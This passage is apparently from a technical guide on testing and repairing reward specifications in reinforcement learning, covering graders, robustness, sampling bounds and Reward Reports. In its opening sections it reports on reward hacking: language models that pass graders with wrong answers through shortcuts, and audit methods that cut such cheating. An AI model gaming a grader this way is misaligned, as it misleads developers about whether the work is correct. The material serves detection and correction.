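- Even if the developer knows that some accepted answers are wrong, no method that uses only the record can guarantee better than a coin flip on any particular one.
- No adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without also reducing the correct ones. An adjustment that works under one definition of "correct" does the opposite when the right and wrong answers swap places.

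A rising reward doesn't show whether an agent is giving more correct answers or more wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the share of correct answers falls from 50 to 30 percent while the share of wrong but accepted answers rises from 10 to 50 percent, the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

The proofs assume that the grader stays fixed, that it never fails a correct answer, and that the developer knows nothing about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. The last assumption is strong, because a person who knows the task can read the program that prints 4,812 and see what is wrong. So reading the agent's work can still help, but the reader needs knowledge of the intent that the record lacks. Altered copies of the data file also add information, but once an answer passes all of them, the same uncertainty returns.

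Moya and colleagues tested one remedy, which is to have someone check a share of the accepted answers and use the results to correct the training. A small language model had to replace digits in a sequence, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning.

| Training | Accepted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
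| With checks on all accepted answers | not given here | 97.2% |
| With checks on a quarter of them | not given here | 95.2% |

Checking a quarter of the answers worked almost as well as checking them all, probably because nearly all the wrong answers came from the same shortcut. An agent with many different shortcuts would be harder to correct.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied which answers to check when reliable checks are expensive. They trained with GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of 16, a wrongly passed answer gets a weight of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if there are eight passes, and 0.25 if there are 15. They therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first.

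They also gave a detected cheat less reward than an honest failure. If every pass in a group is a cheat and each gets the same reward as a failure, all the answers tie and the model learns nothing from them. A lower reward pushes the model away from cheating. On programming problems, this combination reduced cheating from about a quarter of answers to nearly zero within about ten training steps. With the same penalty and budget rule, checking groups in random order used about twice as many checks, and 36 to 52 percent of answers were cheats late in training.

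Li and colleagues assume that the expensive check is reliable, so the tester has to test that check as well. Answers chosen this way, like environments chosen to expose faults, don't show how often the grader is wrong, so the tester also needs a random sample of accepted answers. If all 300 answers in such a sample are correct, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of that agent's accepted answers on those tasks are wrong. The tester needs a separate random sample of rejected answers to find correct work that the grader failed, which the SWE-bench audits suggest is common.

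## Deciding whether a specification is brittle or robust, and repairing it

After the tests, the tester has to decide whether the specification is good enough to use. A good specification is usually called "robust", but the word has two meanings. A specification can keep its meaning across large changes, so that a reward for reaching the goal still leads the agent to the goal in a longer corridor. It can also let an agent do almost as well as possible when its estimates of the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. A specification can have one property without the other, and a change that improves one can damage the other.

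### Staying in a good state forever

Littman and colleagues give a small example of the conflict. An agent in a good state stays there on each step with probability p, and its task is to stay forever. If p is 1, the agent is certain to succeed. If p is 0.999, it lasts 1,000 steps with probability 0.37 and 10,000 steps with probability 0.00005, and its chance of staying forever is 0.

An agent that learns from experience can't reliably tell these cases apart. If p = 0.999, it has a 37 percent chance of seeing no exit in 1,000 tries. More tries help, but p could always be too close to 1 for the agent to tell the difference.

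Littman and colleagues solve this by letting the requirement expire. On each step in the good state, the requirement ends in success with probability 1 − μ and continues with probability μ. If V is the chance of success from the good state, then

V = (1 − μ) + μpV

The second term covers the case where the requirement continues and the agent stays, which puts it back where it started. Solving for V gives

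V = (1 − μ)/(1 − μp)

With μ = 0.9, this is 1 for p = 1 and 0.991 for p = 0.999, so a small error in p now has a small effect. (The paper prints the denominator as 1 − μ + p, which would give an agent that is certain to stay only a 9 percent chance of success. The printed formula is nearly right if p there means the chance of leaving.)

But with μ = 0.9, the requirement lasts only 10 steps on average rather than forever, which can change the best action. Suppose the agent can also move to a room where it will be permanently safe, with a 2 percent chance of falling on the way.

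| Chance μ that the requirement continues | Average length in steps | Value of staying, p = 1 | Value of staying, p = 0.999 | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.910 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| 1 (forever) | No end | 1 | 0 | 0.980 |

When p is 0.999, a designer who means "forever" wants the agent to move, but with μ = 0.9 the optimal policy is to stay, and the agent eventually leaves the good state. Raising μ to 0.99 fixes this, but an error of 0.001 in p then changes the value of staying by 0.09 instead of 0.009. Even with μ = 0.99, once p exceeds about 0.9998, the agent again stays when it should move. Yang and colleagues describe a similar limitation in several methods that turn a logical formula into a reward with adjustable settings. The optimal policies match the formula only in a limit that the settings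 never reach.

### A formal definition

Alur and colleagues use "robust" in the second sense. Let M be the true environment and M′ the agent's estimate of it, with the same states, actions, starting state and labels. A specification is **robust** if, for every M and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that

if every transition probability in M′ is within δ of its value in M, then every policy that is optimal in M′ is within ε of optimal in M.

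Discounted rewards satisfy this definition, but safety tasks and long-run average rewards don't. For example, suppose staying put is certain to work and moving to the safe room succeeds only 1 percent of the time. An agent that estimates p as 0.999999 calculates that staying has probability 0 of working forever, so it chooses to move, which fails 99 percent of the time. An even smaller error would have the same effect, so no δ is small enough.

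These results are almost the reverse of those for large changes. A reward machine with a long-run average reward keeps the meaning of a safety or reachability task under any transition probabilities but doesn't tolerate small errors. A discounted reward tolerates small errors but can lose the task's meaning when the probabilities change.

Alur and colleagues also asked whether a clever conversion could avoid this conflict. The conversion may add states and actions to the environment, but it can't use the transition probabilities, and each step in the new environment may use at most one step in the old one. They proved that no such conversion turns every safety task into a discounted reward while guaranteeing that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for the task:

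1. Take two environments that differ by a tiny δ but need opposite policies, as in the example above.
2. The conversion doesn't use the probabilities, so it makes the same changes and produces the same reward for both. The two converted environments also differ by at most δ.
3. Discounted rewards tolerate small errors, so a policy that is optimal in one converted environment is nearly optimal in the other.
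4. Converted back, that policy would have to be nearly optimal in both original environments, which is impossible.

They state the same result for reachability, where a tiny error can matter just as much. If the agent's chance of leaving a waiting room is 0 at each step, it never reaches the target, but if the chance is one in a billion, it eventually does. They leave open whether a conversion that takes unlimited steps in the original environment could work.

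Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a logic that tolerates small errors but changes what a specification means. "Always stay off the grass" has a value of 1 − λⁿ if the agent first steps on grass at step n, so delaying a failure counts as partial success. "Reach the goal" has a value of λⁿ if the agent arrives at step n, and a task that combines the two gets the lower of the two values. If the only route to the goal crosses grass, the optimal policy with λ = 0.99 waits about 69 steps before setting off. A designer would probably want the agent either to cross at once or to stay put.

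A fixed deadline is often a better compromise. According to *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), a task in linear temporal logic can be learned with a guaranteed limit on the number of samples, whatever the environment's probabilities, only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether the agent has succeeded. "Stay for 1,000 steps" qualifies, and an error of δ in p changes its success probability by at most 1,000δ. This task preserves the designer's intent if 1,000 steps is how long the agent needs to stay.

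A tester can check for the second kind of robustness separately. They shift the transition probabilities by as much as the estimates could be wrong, solve the task again, and score the resulting policy in the original environment. Below, "robust" has the first meaning unless stated otherwise.

### Reporting the verdict

The tester should report where the specification works and where it fails, because others can't do much with a single word. For the corridor with a pit, the report could look like this:

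| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Intent | Reach the goal and stay out of the pit |
| Specification | −1 per step, +10 at the goal; the goal and the pit end the episode; no discounting |
| Corridor length, dry floor | Valid up to 10 steps, tied at 11, invalid from 12 |
| Corridor length, half of all steps slip | Valid up to 5 steps, tied at 6, invalid from 7 |
| Discount factor, 5-step corridor, dry floor | Valid for γ of 0.61 or more |
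| Worst regret found | 100 percentage points of success: the optimal policy never reaches the goal |
| Kind of change that broke it | Anything that makes the walk to the goal cost more than ending the episode |
| Not tested | A pit between the agent and the goal, moving obstacles, faulty sensors |

The tester should also vary conditions together, as the two rows for corridor length show. An 8-step corridor passes on a dry floor and a 4-step corridor passes on a slick one, but an 8-step corridor with a slick floor fails.

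Whether this specification counts as robust depends on where the agent will work. If no corridor is longer than 6 steps and the floor stays dry, the specification has a margin of 4 steps. If some corridors are 10 steps long, a corridor just one step longer produces a tie. The tester should set the required margin and the largest acceptable regret before looking at the results, for the same reason that the statement of intent should come first.

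### What a clean random sample supports

When the tester can't check every environment, a random sample limits how often the reward could be failing. If it fails in a share f of environments, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

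| Random environments with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A reward that passes in 12 randomly chosen environments could still fail in more than one in five environments. This doesn't apply to Booth and colleagues' grid, which had only 12 possible placements, so a reward that is valid in all 12 has no untested placement in which it could fail.

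Here n is the number of environments, not episodes. A thousand runs in the same 12 houses are still a sample of 12, because a fault that depends on the layout will appear in every run in a house or in none. If the tester finds one failure in 60 environments, the upper limit rises from 4.9 to about 7.7 percent. If the designer then repairs the reward, it has to pass in 60 new environments to bring the limit back to 4.9 percent. Passing in the original 60 isn't enough, because the designer had those environments in view when making the repair.

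The limit also holds only if the test environments come from the same distribution as the deployment environments. Suppose a simulator generates dry corridors of 1 to 10 steps, while a fifth of the corridors in the real building are longer than 11 steps. The corridor reward will pass in every simulated environment, however many are tested, and fail in a fifth of the real ones.

### Signs of brittleness

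Some signs suggest that a reward will break even if it has passed every test so far.

A weight that works only in a narrow interval is one of them. The ends of that interval depend on the environment, as the penalties in the slipping example did, so a small change can move the interval away from the chosen weight. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how narrow these intervals can be. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and not running out of energy 99 percent of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement.

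| Requirements with a penalty | Combinations tried | Combinations that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Some of the failures may be learning faults, since these were trained agents, and a good combination could lie between the seven sizes tested. Still, a designer who found one of the two successes by trial and error would have little reason to expect it to work on another map. A quick check is to halve and double each weight and solve the task again.

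Nearly equal returns for the intended behaviour and its best rival are a similar warning sign. The agent in P23 gave up eating to gain about 0.03 per step, and making a route one step longer can reverse a gap that small.

Rewards for means rather than ends are brittle because whether a means leads to its end depends on the environment. A bonus for entering the kitchen helps the delivery robot while the table is there, but it rewards a detour once the table moves to the dining room.

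A specification may also be brittle if an input to the reward never varied during testing, because the weight on that input is untested. For example, tests in a garden without lava don't test the weight on lava. The tester can find such inputs by recording the lowest and highest values of every input across all the tests.

A reward that the designer tuned on the test environments is also suspect. Suppose a designer tries 20 versions of a reward, each of which would fail in 20 percent of environments. Any one version has a 7 percent chance of passing in all 12 random test environments. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 76 percent. The designer will choose a version that passes, although it is no better than the others.

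### Matching the repair to the fault

The right repair depends on why the reward failed, and each repair has a cost.

| Fault | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The right reward depends on what has already happened | Add memory | More states to learn |
| The agent can profit from a bonus meant to guide it | Remove the bonus or put it in potential-based form | Learning may be slower |
| Requirements compete through fixed weights | Replace the weights with limits | Training is more complicated, and the limits may be impossible to meet |
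| The tests never covered a feature | Keep its weight uncertain and ask the designer | An overcautious agent, and the designer's time |
| No single reward works in every environment | Use a separate reward for each | The system has to recognise where it is |
| No affordable repair works | Limit deployment | The agent is less useful |

Littman and colleagues illustrate how adding memory can repair a specification, using a grid of 25 squares. The agent must reach a red square without touching blue, then go to a green one. After reaching red, it may cross blue. A reward without memory would need to make both red and green attractive, so the agent might stop at either. With memory, the optimal policy goes around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to green. Adding memory increases the number of states from 25 to 98. Further requirements can multiply the number again, and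 more states usually mean more training.

Removing a guiding bonus makes it easy to see what the reward encourages, but the agent may then rarely find the goal by chance. Potential-based shaping keeps some guidance without changing the optimal policies.

**Limits instead of weights.** Roy and colleagues, who worked on characters for video games, let the designer state how often something may happen, such as "in lava on at most 1 percent of steps". The training algorithm then adjusts the weights itself, using the formula

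L = J_R − λ₁(J₁ − d₁) − λ₂(J₂ − d₂) − …

Here J_R is the return on the main task, J₁ is how often the first unwanted behaviour occurs, d₁ is its limit, and λ₁ is its weight. While the agent exceeds a limit, the weight on that behaviour rises. Once the agent is within the limit, the weight falls and the main task counts for more. Very large weights can make training unstable, so Roy and colleagues scale all the weights to add up to 1. With many limits, this can leave almost no weight for the main task, so they also add success at the main task as a requirement.

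A limit of 1 percent of steps on lava can keep its meaning on a new map where a penalty of 2 would not. But the algorithm has to train again on the new map, because weights frozen after the first map have the same problem as a fixed penalty. An agent can also get around the limit by taking more steps. Crossing 3 squares of lava on a 30-step trip breaks the limit, but the agent meets it if it first wanders for 270 steps. To prevent this, the main reward has to discourage wandering, or the designer can limit the number of lava steps per trip instead.

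**Uncertainty about untested features.** Keeping several possible weights for a feature, as in inverse reward design, suits rare features that could do serious damage. If the agent often meets unfamiliar but harmless objects, it will get little done because it treats them all with caution.

**Separate rewards.** A designer can use one reward for dry floors and another for wet ones. The robot then needs a reliable detector for the type of floor. The tester has to test this detector as part of the specification, including what happens when it is wrong or the floor is partly wet. Any other type of floor has no reward until someone writes one.

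**Limited deployment.** The corridor reward is safe to use on dry floors in corridors of up to 10 steps. The designer can enforce this limit with a check that stops the agent anywhere else. This is often the easiest repair, but the check must work without the agent's cooperation, and somebody has to notice when the building changes.

After any repair, the tester should run the old environments again as well as new ones, because a repair can cause a new fault. For example, a new rule for ending episodes can bring back the problem of the corridor with a pit.

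### Keeping a record

These verdicts are useful only if the next engineer can find them. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard document for this purpose, called a Reward Report. Developers already had model cards for trained models and datasheets for datasets. A Reward Report describes what a system is optimising and why, and its developers keep updating it after deployment. They also record the features and metrics they considered and rejected, which can save a later engineer from repeating a failed idea.

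Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a template with six sections. Much of a tester's verdict fits into it:

| Section of the template | What a tester can record there |
|---|---|
| System details | Who is responsible and when this reward is in use |
| Optimization intent | The statement of intent, the task metric, and known cases of reward hacking |
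| Institutional interface | Who the system affects and how they can object |
| Implementation | How the designer chose the weights, and how the system measures each input |
| Evaluation | The ranges tested, and how far the results apply to deployment |
| System maintenance | When to test again, and a log of changes |

The template includes a question about the range of each simulator setting. A tester should add two more, one about the point where the reward stops being valid and one about the worst regret found.

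One worked example covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. Its report raises questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model and which outputs would make the designers take it offline.

There is little sign that companies have taken up the idea. Lambert teaches it in *Deep RL Course* on the AI platform Hugging Face, but he helped invent the idea. The Reward Reports project page links to a template and a public collection of reports, but lists no companies that use them.

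Developers' public records also suggest that the problem remains. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their AI models. Eight keep a public log of changes, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) record changes in the behaviour of existing versions. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. The study covers public records about models, so it doesn't show what companies record internally about their rewards.

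Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for new tests or disclosure, and a tester can adapt them to rewards:

- **Components.** Someone edits the reward, the discount factor, the ending rules, the grader or the agent's tools.
- **Drift.** The agent's behaviour changes on a fixed set of environments, although nobody has reported an edit.
- **Capability.** The agent learns to do something it couldn't do before, such as flipping a Lego block.

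The last trigger is easy to overlook because the reward and the environment may both be unchanged. The fixed set for the drift trigger needs replacing now and then, since developers may start tuning the system to it.

Newer projects build the record into the software. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system that stores each version of a reward for tool-using agents with its scope and repair history. Every published criterion must have at least one test, and requirements the system can't turn into a test stay on a separate list as unknown. The software in *Signed RL Environments* (2026) keeps a signed record of each episode, from which anyone can recompute the reward. If a reward looks wrong, a tester can read the episode action by action.

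With records like these, a team could rescore old episodes after repairing a reward and see which verdicts change. But the old episodes contain only what agents did under the old reward, so the tester still has to solve the task or train an agent again to find out what the new reward encourages.
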